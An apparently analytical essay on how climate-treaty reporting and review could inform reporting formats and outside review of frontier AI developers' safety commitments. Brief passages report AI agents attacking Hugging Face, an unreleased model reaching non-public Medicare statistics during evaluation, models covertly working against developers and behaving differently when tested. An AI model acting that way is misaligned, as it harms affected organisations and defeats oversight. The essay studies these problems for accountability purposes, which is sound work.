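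The bottom row of the table is evidence against the idea that shaming will raise ambition. In that version, critics said the US was doing too little, but their criticism made almost no difference because the government had kept its promise. A country with a target as easy as South Africa's would have little to fear from such criticism.

Governments might respond to pressure by promising less. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns of the opposite danger, that social pressure could push countries into pledges they are unwilling or unable to fulfil. Widespread failure could then damage confidence in the treaty. How governments respond may depend largely on whether critics focus on weak targets or missed ones.

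### Where insiders think shaming works

Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed people involved in the climate negotiations. Among respondents, 77% agreed with using the transparency framework to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, respondents thought naming and shaming would work best in rich countries with strong institutions.

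Those are also countries where voters, courts and journalists can hold a government to its targets without foreign help, so if the respondents are right, shaming works best in the countries that need it least.

The negotiators also thought that criticism from non-governmental organisations would be more effective than criticism from other governments, according to KPBS (2023), a public broadcaster in San Diego. Campaigners can't ask questions in the FMCP, but they can use the published answers, which may be the more useful part of the exercise.

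Negotiators know their own governments well, but they were predicting the effects of shaming, not reporting cases where it had worked. They may also overrate a process they have spent years of their careers on.

The OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* has a similar weakness. It asked officials and outside experts to imagine a world without the treaty. The survey drew 70 responses from governments in 64 countries and 178 from other experts, mostly academics. On a scale from 0% (strongly disagree) to 100% (strongly agree), officials gave an average of 70% to the statement that their country's climate policies were stringent in 2024, and 41% for the imagined world without the treaty. The outside experts, who judged the world as a whole, gave 52% and 32%.

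These differences are large, but respondents had to imagine a world that nobody can observe, and the officials were judging a treaty that their own governments carry out. The answers also cover the whole agreement, so they don't separate the effect of reporting from the effect of setting targets.

### Did the first reports shape the new targets?

The most direct test would be whether countries used their first BTRs to write the NDCs that followed. Participants in Bangkok listed ways to do this. A country needs its inventory to set a target in tonnes, and its projections show what emissions to expect under existing policies. But GIZ notes that in most countries different experts draft the two documents.

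The timing also made it difficult for reviews to influence targets, because countries' first transparency reports and new NDCs were due only six weeks apart. By July 2026, countries had submitted 149 new NDCs and expert teams had completed 84 reviews, so at least 65 countries must have chosen their targets before their first report was reviewed.

The data could still have helped, since officials had their own drafts long before any reviewer saw them. The participants listed ways a biennial transparency report can inform a target, but their list doesn't include a target that changed because of one.

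### The case for waiting

The strongest defence of the system is that the duty to report creates a permanent team inside the government, which can improve policy with very little foreign pressure. On this view, when the team finds that a policy is cutting emissions by less than its ministry claimed, other ministries can see the figures too. After two or three reports, the government fixes the policy or uses the better information to design its next target. Neither a half-hour game played by students nor a survey about foreign criticism could detect these effects.

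This is plausible, and it fits what practitioners say about their first reports. The trouble is that its supporters can answer every disappointing result by asking for another cycle. To test it, researchers would need evidence such as:

- **Staff.** Do the teams that countries set up for their first BTR still exist when the third is due at the end of 2028, and does the government pay for them itself?
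- **Use.** Do budgets, laws and cabinet papers draw on the reports, and do governments change policies that their own figures show to be failing?
- **Comparison.** Do countries that had an early expert review correct more problems, or adopt stronger policies, than similar countries still in the queue?

Because reviews are backlogged, countries that have been reviewed can be compared with those still waiting. But the countries reviewed first probably had more capable governments to begin with, which would bias the comparison. The secretariat could make the test much stronger by randomly choosing the review order among countries that submit reports at about the same time.

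The next round of NDCs, due in 2030, will be the first that most countries can base on several reports and at least one review. If the reports have become more complete by then, but countries that reported well have no stronger policies or targets than similar countries that reported badly, it would be hard to argue that the benefits of reporting and review are just slow to arrive.

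## What would a common reporting format for AI commitments contain?

A common format for the Seoul commitments could borrow the layout of the climate tables, though it would have figures for only some of what companies promised. For example, a developer can count the days between a model's release and its safety report, but it has no comparable figure for how much danger remains after safeguards are in place.

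### Two existing templates

One detailed proposal comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, sorted the information that developers should report into three categories:

- **Development and deployment:** current and planned training runs, the data and computing power behind them, and how people use the models. Only governments would receive this.
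- **Risks and harms:** the results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive this.
- **Mitigations:** technical safeguards, security, staff screening and audits, including cases where these failed. The same three groups would receive this.

Companies would have a reason to join because only developers that contributed information would receive it from the others. Kolt and colleagues also list specific items to report for two kinds of risk. For biological risk, for example, a developer would report who tested the model and whether the model could explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. But most of the items are descriptions and documents, and the proposal leaves open whether a report is due a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches a threshold.

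Anthropic already uses the other template. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence on what the company's models can do, the safeguards on them, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for continuing. Like a biennial transparency report, it also looks back, covering safeguards that have changed since the last report and safety goals the company missed.

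In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of those goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These goals are easy to check, but launching a project is no evidence that it will work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

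### Indicators for the eight commitments

Neither template has an indicator for each Seoul commitment. The indicators in the table's second column are illustrations based on the commitments' wording, and no source proposes them as a set. The last column gives the closest item in a published proposal or company policy.

| No. | Possible indicator | What needs a description | Closest existing item |
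|---|---|---|---|
| I | Share of new models with a completed severe-risk assessment before release | How thorough the assessment was | Kolt and colleagues: test results from before and after release |
| II | Each model's status for each risk: below the threshold, cannot rule out, or reached | Why the company chose that threshold | Anthropic: Risk Reports discuss whether models have crossed thresholds |
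| III | No common measure; a status for each safeguard (planned, in place or dropped) | How well the safeguards work | Kolt and colleagues: descriptions of safeguards |
| IV | Times a model reached a threshold, and the delays or restrictions that followed | The reasons for each decision | Anthropic: reasons for continuing development |
| V | Share of staff or spending that goes to safety and security | What the investment achieved | Williams and Freund: minimum staffing or investment for safety goals |
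| VI | Confirmed breaches of the company's own framework | The cause and seriousness of each | Anthropic: quarterly updates on possible breaches, for its board |
| VII | Days from release to published report; number of withheld entries | Why the company withheld them | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4: public notice of redactions |
| VIII | Days of outside testing before release | What access the testers had and what they found | Kolt and colleagues: results of external tests |

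Commitments I, VII and VIII are the easiest to count because a company should already have the dates. Commitment III needs a description because nobody can yet measure how much risk a safeguard removes.

For Commitment V, a company can report a figure for effort but not for results. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, Anthropic expected its stricter security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to do security or closely related work. Other companies could report their own percentages, but they would first have to agree on which jobs count as closely related.

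A count of zero is hard to interpret for Commitments IV and VI. If a company reports that no model reached a threshold, its models may be safe, its threshold may be very high or its tests may be poor. If it reports no breaches of its framework, it may not have looked for any. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. A company that publishes no such list has not necessarily followed its rules more closely.

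### A table for an invented developer

The table below shows entries for an imaginary developer that released five models in one year and assessed three of them before release. It uses two of the climate system's notation keys, C for "confidential" and NE for "not estimated".

| Model | Assessment complete before release? | Days from release to report | Days of outside testing before release | Status against cyberattack threshold |
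|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 20 | Below |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 10 | Below |
| 3 | Yes | 10 | C | Reached |
| 4 | No | 40 | 0 | Below |
| 5 | No | 75 | 0 | NE |

In a narrative report, this company could truthfully write that it assesses its models for severe risks, works with outside testers and publishes its findings. The table shows that it finished its assessment before release for only 60% of its models. It published its reports an average of 25 days after release, but the reports on models 4 and 5 took 40 and 75 days. Those were also the only two models that had no outside testing before release.

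Readers can also see that model 3 reached the threshold and that the company released it. The entry for Commitment IV would list the safeguards the company added before the release. People are using model 5, but the company still does not know whether it has reached the threshold.

The climate rules let countries report a source as NE ("not estimated") on grounds of insignificance only if it is below 0.05% of total emissions. A developer can't apply that test to an untested model because it has no figure for its total risk. The format could instead allow NE only where a model was no more capable than one the company had already tested. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule, which called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements.

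The first column is probably the weakest, because "yes" could mean months of work or an afternoon of automated tests. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought it had probably not badly underestimated its models. But a table would have shown the same "yes" for those tests as for better ones, so each entry needs a note on methods.

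### How the format would record Anthropic's rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Any rule on explaining weakened promises would need to handle changes like this. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require a country that changes a method to explain the reasons and the effect, but only recommend that it list abandoned policies. A stricter rule for AI could require a single table row showing the old promise, the new one and whether the new one is weaker or stronger.

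| Commitment | Promise in May 2025 | Promise from 24 February 2026 | Direction | Company's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Pause training if a model needs stricter security that is not yet ready. Exception: Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | For highly capable models, delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Weaker for future models; existing safeguards stay | A company that pauses alone could leave less careful rivals to set the pace |

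Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, but the announcement, Anthropic (2026), never uses the word "pause". According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. The policy's changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and a link. Readers had to compare two long documents to learn what had happened to the pledge, and the row would have made that unnecessary.

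The row also corrects a mistake in the other direction. A footnote in the 2025 policy contained the exception for rivals, although the new policy says the old one required safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did. The earlier pledge was less firm than many people thought, so the change was smaller than a headline about a broken promise would suggest.

Anthropic had several reasons besides competition:

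- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and action on safety had been slow.
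- **Feasibility.** Anthropic doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old rules distorted the company's risk assessments, because assessors had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold if doing so could lead to a pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

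In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic told Karnofsky that the change broke "a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Another said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the new Risk Reports.

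It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. In AGORA's copy of the text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case has no exception for competitors, but companies may change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it had stated in its policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

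Companies are unlikely to label their own changes "weaker", so the format would need a test for the direction column. One option is to ask whether the old promise would have required a delay that the new one does not. Anthropic's change would count as weaker under this test. Suppose a new model could help a state weapons programme but could not dramatically accelerate AI research, and no rival was close to building a similar one. The old policy called for stricter safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed such a model. The new promises to delay don't cover it, because they apply only to models that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

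### The missing unit

Dates and counts can be compared between companies, but they measure how a developer behaves, not how dangerous its models are. Training compute is the most obvious substitute for the tonne of carbon dioxide because it has a standard unit. But Kolt and colleagues record that an executive order by President Biden set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models and at 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. This difference implies that the same amount of compute does not always mean the same danger.

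Anthropic tried to improve on raw compute with "Effective Compute", which also accounts for better algorithms. But under its 2025 policy it had no way to measure improvements made after the main training run, so it used six months of elapsed time instead. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to include in the table than for comparing their risks.

Common capability thresholds would come closer to what readers want to know. The difficulty is agreeing on them, when even one company has trouble keeping its own definition fixed. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research:

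1. In May 2025 the lower of two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in progress.
2. In February 2026 a single threshold replaced them: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.
3. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.
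4. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate, but AI tools doubled it, back to normal. In that case, no model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold under the July definition, but a company that measured only the effect of the tools would report that one had. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

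Under a rule like the climate one on recalculation, a developer that changed a threshold or a test would report its latest model under both the old and new versions, so readers could tell a safer model from a looser definition. The format would also need the "cannot rule out" status, because a simple "no" would leave out a developer's doubts. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

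Incident counts are a poorer substitute. They can be added up, but a count gives the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the same weight as a model posting a document online in order to cite it. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is unlikely. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covers actual harms from deployed systems but not near misses, and contains little about catastrophic risks.

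None of the three would let a reader add up the risk from different companies. A first version could compare developers on dates and procedures but track dangerous capabilities company by company, much as the Paris progress tables track each country.

### Gaming

The imaginary developer could raise its score without doing any more testing. If it called models 4 and 5 "updates", it would have assessed three new models out of three instead of three out of five. Countries can't do this as easily because the IPCC guidelines list the emission sources they must cover. A format for AI would need its own definition of a new model, perhaps based on an increase in compute or in scores on a standard set of tests. Developers could still design releases to stay just below the threshold.

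Deadlines can also have side effects. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 breached a three-month testing interval, and the company then extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may be right, but the longer interval also made another breach less likely. A table that listed the old interval beside the new one would let readers consider both explanations.

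Under the climate rules, a country that has estimated emissions from a source cannot later drop that source from its reports. A similar rule for AI tests would stop a developer from abandoning a test when its results got worse. The rule would soon become impractical, though, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Developers could reasonably retire a test after running it alongside its replacement for one reporting round.

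Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from running rigorous tests. An NE in the table would at least show that a result was missing. Kolt and colleagues also suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, which goes beyond anything in the Paris system.

### Commercial secrecy

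The climate system lets a country combine figures to protect confidential information, as long as expert reviewers can still see how it produced them. Suppose outsiders spent 25 days testing the imaginary developer's model 3, and the developer wants to keep that figure secret. If it published the figures for the other four models and a total of 55 days for all five, anyone could work out the missing figure by subtraction. It would have to combine the figure with another model's, for example by reporting 35 days for models 2 and 3 together.

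This should work for many commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose giving details of a model's design only to governments. They also suggest removing companies' names from some reports, but admit that readers might guess the company from the tests it ran. That seems likely because there are so few frontier developers.

Dangerous information is harder to handle than confidential factory data, whose leak could cost a company money. A leaked account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help an attacker, so reviewers of such material may need much tighter security than climate experts work with.

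The C key could also be more specific. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its grounds for redacting a Risk Report. A separate code for each would show whether a company said it was mostly protecting the public or its business, though not whether the reason was genuine.

### The burden on small developers

A small AI company could declare for itself that it needs relaxed rules and say when it will improve its reporting, as developing countries do under the Paris Agreement. Kolt and colleagues expect some developers to lack the resources to collect and report everything, and Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

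Self-declared flexibility is riskier with companies than with countries, because companies save money by reporting less and one with few staff can still build a dangerous model. It would be safer to base how much a company may leave out on its model. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for customer service could fill in only a few rows, while one that trains a highly capable model would complete the whole table.

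Large developers have limited time too. Karnofsky warns that rules requiring great effort for a modest safety benefit can pull safety staff away from more important work. But much of the information should already exist. Williams and Freund find that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with California's existing expectations for developers and those in the EU's code of practice. If the common format used the same definitions, a company could collect the data once and use it for all three.

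## Who could review AI developers' reports, and what would they need to see?

Developers would fill in the dates, statuses and codes in the last section's tables themselves, so somebody else would have to check them. Under the Paris Agreement, the secretariat chooses the review team. Frontier AI developers have mostly chosen their own reviewers and negotiated what each reviewer may see and publish.

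### Government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers' money, and it can employ staff cleared to handle weapons secrets. But it has no legal power to demand a model, and if it published a harsh finding, the company could refuse to provide its next model. The Seoul text asks companies to share fuller information with trusted actors such as their home government, but most frontier developers' home government is not the UK's.

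The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. It receives model reports under the EU's code of practice, and under the AI Act it can request documents and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission, which the office belongs to, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the office the strongest candidate on paper. But so little of a model report becomes public that outsiders would find it hard to tell how thoroughly the office had checked it.

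### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and his company committed to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since given evaluators access on quite different terms.

Anthropic gave the non-profit METR the fullest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

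OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests pick up behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and OpenAI also intends to have it test the systems that monitor its models.
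- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares three of these arrangements. The details on Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The details on Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

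| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

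Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she added that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

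Even Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees have limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would probably go elsewhere. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

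The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. Some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the Australian one described below, involved models that OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

Evaluators who see more can also reach conclusions that the public can't check. From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked at Anthropic on a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted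 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding details makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a fair reason, and climate reviewers also see confidential data that the public does not. But readers of climate reports can usually still see a national total, whereas readers of METR's study have to rely on its judgement in place of most of the evidence. The study began before the September pledge, under broader redaction rights, so METR's first reports under the new terms will be a better test of those terms.

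#### Money and staff

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company to invite them back.

They also have few people. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the Anthropic study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company. A climate team of eight puts in about eight person-weeks during its review week, although its members also work before and after it.

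METR is now embedded at Anthropic, has started work on OpenAI's training run and has investigated incidents at both companies. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, that problem could go unnoticed at two of the leading developers. Climate rules bar the same team from reviewing a country twice in a row, but a similar rule for AI would be hard to follow while so few organisations can carry out these reviews.

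### Paid auditors

Commercial firms could supply more reviewers. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

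Accenture would not qualify by that standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets looser criteria, under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a partner if it wrote a critical report.

The White House accord of 29 September made outside auditors a general promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the single page, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary regime of corporate self-policing. It has four layers:

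1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no standard for what an auditor must test and names no auditors, supervising agency or penalties. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against.

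OpenAI counts its four embedded assessors towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord sets no minimum, so a six-week pilot and a permanent team with full access could both satisfy it.

Illinois will require audits of the developers covered by its law from 2028, but that won't make the auditors independent if developers still choose and pay them. One remedy, borrowed from the climate system, would be for a public body to keep a roster of qualified reviewers and assign them to developers, who would pay into a common fund.

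### An international team

Under a review process modeled on the Paris Agreement's, a secretariat would choose a team of experts from several countries. This would stop companies from picking their own reviewers, and governments outside the United States might trust the team's findings more than those of an American non-profit.

Security is the main obstacle. A leaked model could give a foreign government or a rival company something worth billions of dollars, whereas a leaked inventory of farm emissions does little harm. The US government would probably object to experts nominated by China working inside OpenAI, and China would similarly object to Americans working inside DeepSeek. It would be easier to have reviewers with clearance from their home government inspect the models, and an international team check the published tables and question those reviewers about their methods. But the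 international team's findings would then be no more reliable than the national reviews.

### One outside review from start to finish

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and described its findings and how it conducted the review in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

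METR received a non-public document with more of the evidence. The document included an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages redacted from the public version of a different report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

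Anthropic's case rested mainly on the survey. Most of its automated tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 chose that answer, they could have put the chance anywhere from zero to almost half, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

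Anthropic's report stated that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them before making that statement. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have discovered from the published report.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers altogether, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

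METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR expected the company to make two wording corrections, stating that a participant had not directly answered the question and adding "modest" to the description of the software improvements. It wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, as it had done for an earlier report on sabotage risk (METR (2026)). METR also advised surveying more people and offering a lower answer option, such as "<1% chance", in future surveys, much as climate recommendations apply to a country's next report.

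The review began on 6 March, and METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May, advising readers to use the original. Those nine weeks were quick compared with the EU's wait for its climate report, which took 29 weeks counting only the time after the review week. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it asked for no redactions. When a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked a harsher review elsewhere. Anthropic gave up that veto for METR's embedded team in October.

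Climate reviewers mostly find missing items and unclear methods. METR found one serious problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it mostly objected to Anthropic's reasoning, because METR was free to ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

### What a second source of data would be

METR says it would probably have reached the wrong conclusion if it had worked only from the report. Some later reviewers have had only a report to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the company's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

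Document review would catch a developer that skipped a test or never explained a threshold. To catch a report that is complete and well explained but wrong, a reviewer needs independent evidence, like the satellite measurements used to check methane emissions. The table suggests where to look for it.

| Developer's claim | What a check of documents could find | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|
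| The model is below the threshold | A missing test or an unexplained threshold | The reviewer's own tests, including on versions from earlier in training |
| The safeguards work | A safeguard with no description | Attempts to get around it, and records of what the monitors flagged |
| The company followed its framework | A blank entry | Private interviews with staff, and internal messages |
| There were no other incidents | A blank entry | Samples of agents' activity records, and reports from affected organisations |

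Testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident supports it. A model can do damage while a company is still training it or using it internally.

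A model may also detect that a reviewer is testing it and behave differently, a problem that satellite measurements of methane don't have. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use can help, but they come from the company, and the reviewer has to trust that they are complete.

There is also far too much material for anyone to read. The week before OpenAI appeared at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, it said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack were three researchers with six days on site. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than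 that of human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

A reviewer could work from a sample of activity records, provided that the reviewer, not the developer, selects it. If one in every 1,000 records contained an unreported incident, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one such record about 95% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the incident, and the sample would probably miss a single serious incident among millions of records, so reports from organisations that an agent has affected matter too.

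### Should reviewers judge whether a developer is doing enough?

Climate reviewers may not judge whether a country's target or policies are adequate. The best argument for giving AI reviewers the same limit is that developers now give them access voluntarily. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. If a reviewer could declare a company's safeguards inadequate, the company might offer less access next time or choose a more agreeable reviewer. Honest risk assessors inside the company might also put less in writing.

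Reviewers are not elected, so they may not be the right people to decide whether society should accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe in exchange for better medicines. That is a political question, and two competent review teams could answer it differently.

An AI developer's risk report usually concludes that the remaining risk is low, whereas a country's biennial transparency report (BTR) doesn't have to claim that the country is doing enough. A reviewer who can't say whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion has to leave the most important part of the report unreviewed. A mistaken conclusion about one model could also do harm long before anything like a global stocktake took place.

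METR's practice suggests that AI developers don't need limits on reviewers as strict as those in the climate framework. METR grades the main claims in a risk report on whether the company explained its evidence, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. Climate reviewers assess only the first and part of the second. Anthropic has accepted review on all three, and invited METR back after a critical review.

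In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer limited to checking whether the report was complete could not have said this. METR could say it without deciding how much risk society should accept, because it only had to compare the evidence with a threshold Anthropic had set.

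It is reasonable to bar reviewers from making political judgements, but barring them from judging the company's own conclusions as well would rule out too much. A reviewer could say that a model has probably reached a threshold, or that a safeguard doesn't do what the company claims, and leave governments to decide whether the threshold is too high. One company has tolerated this kind of review, but that is limited evidence that others would agree to it. OpenAI's narrower terms suggest that some would have to be compelled.

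### A breach in June and an email in September

On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing past training incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records.

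The government was therefore unaware of the breach for 84 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry and said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government emails and text messages show delays in Canberra too.

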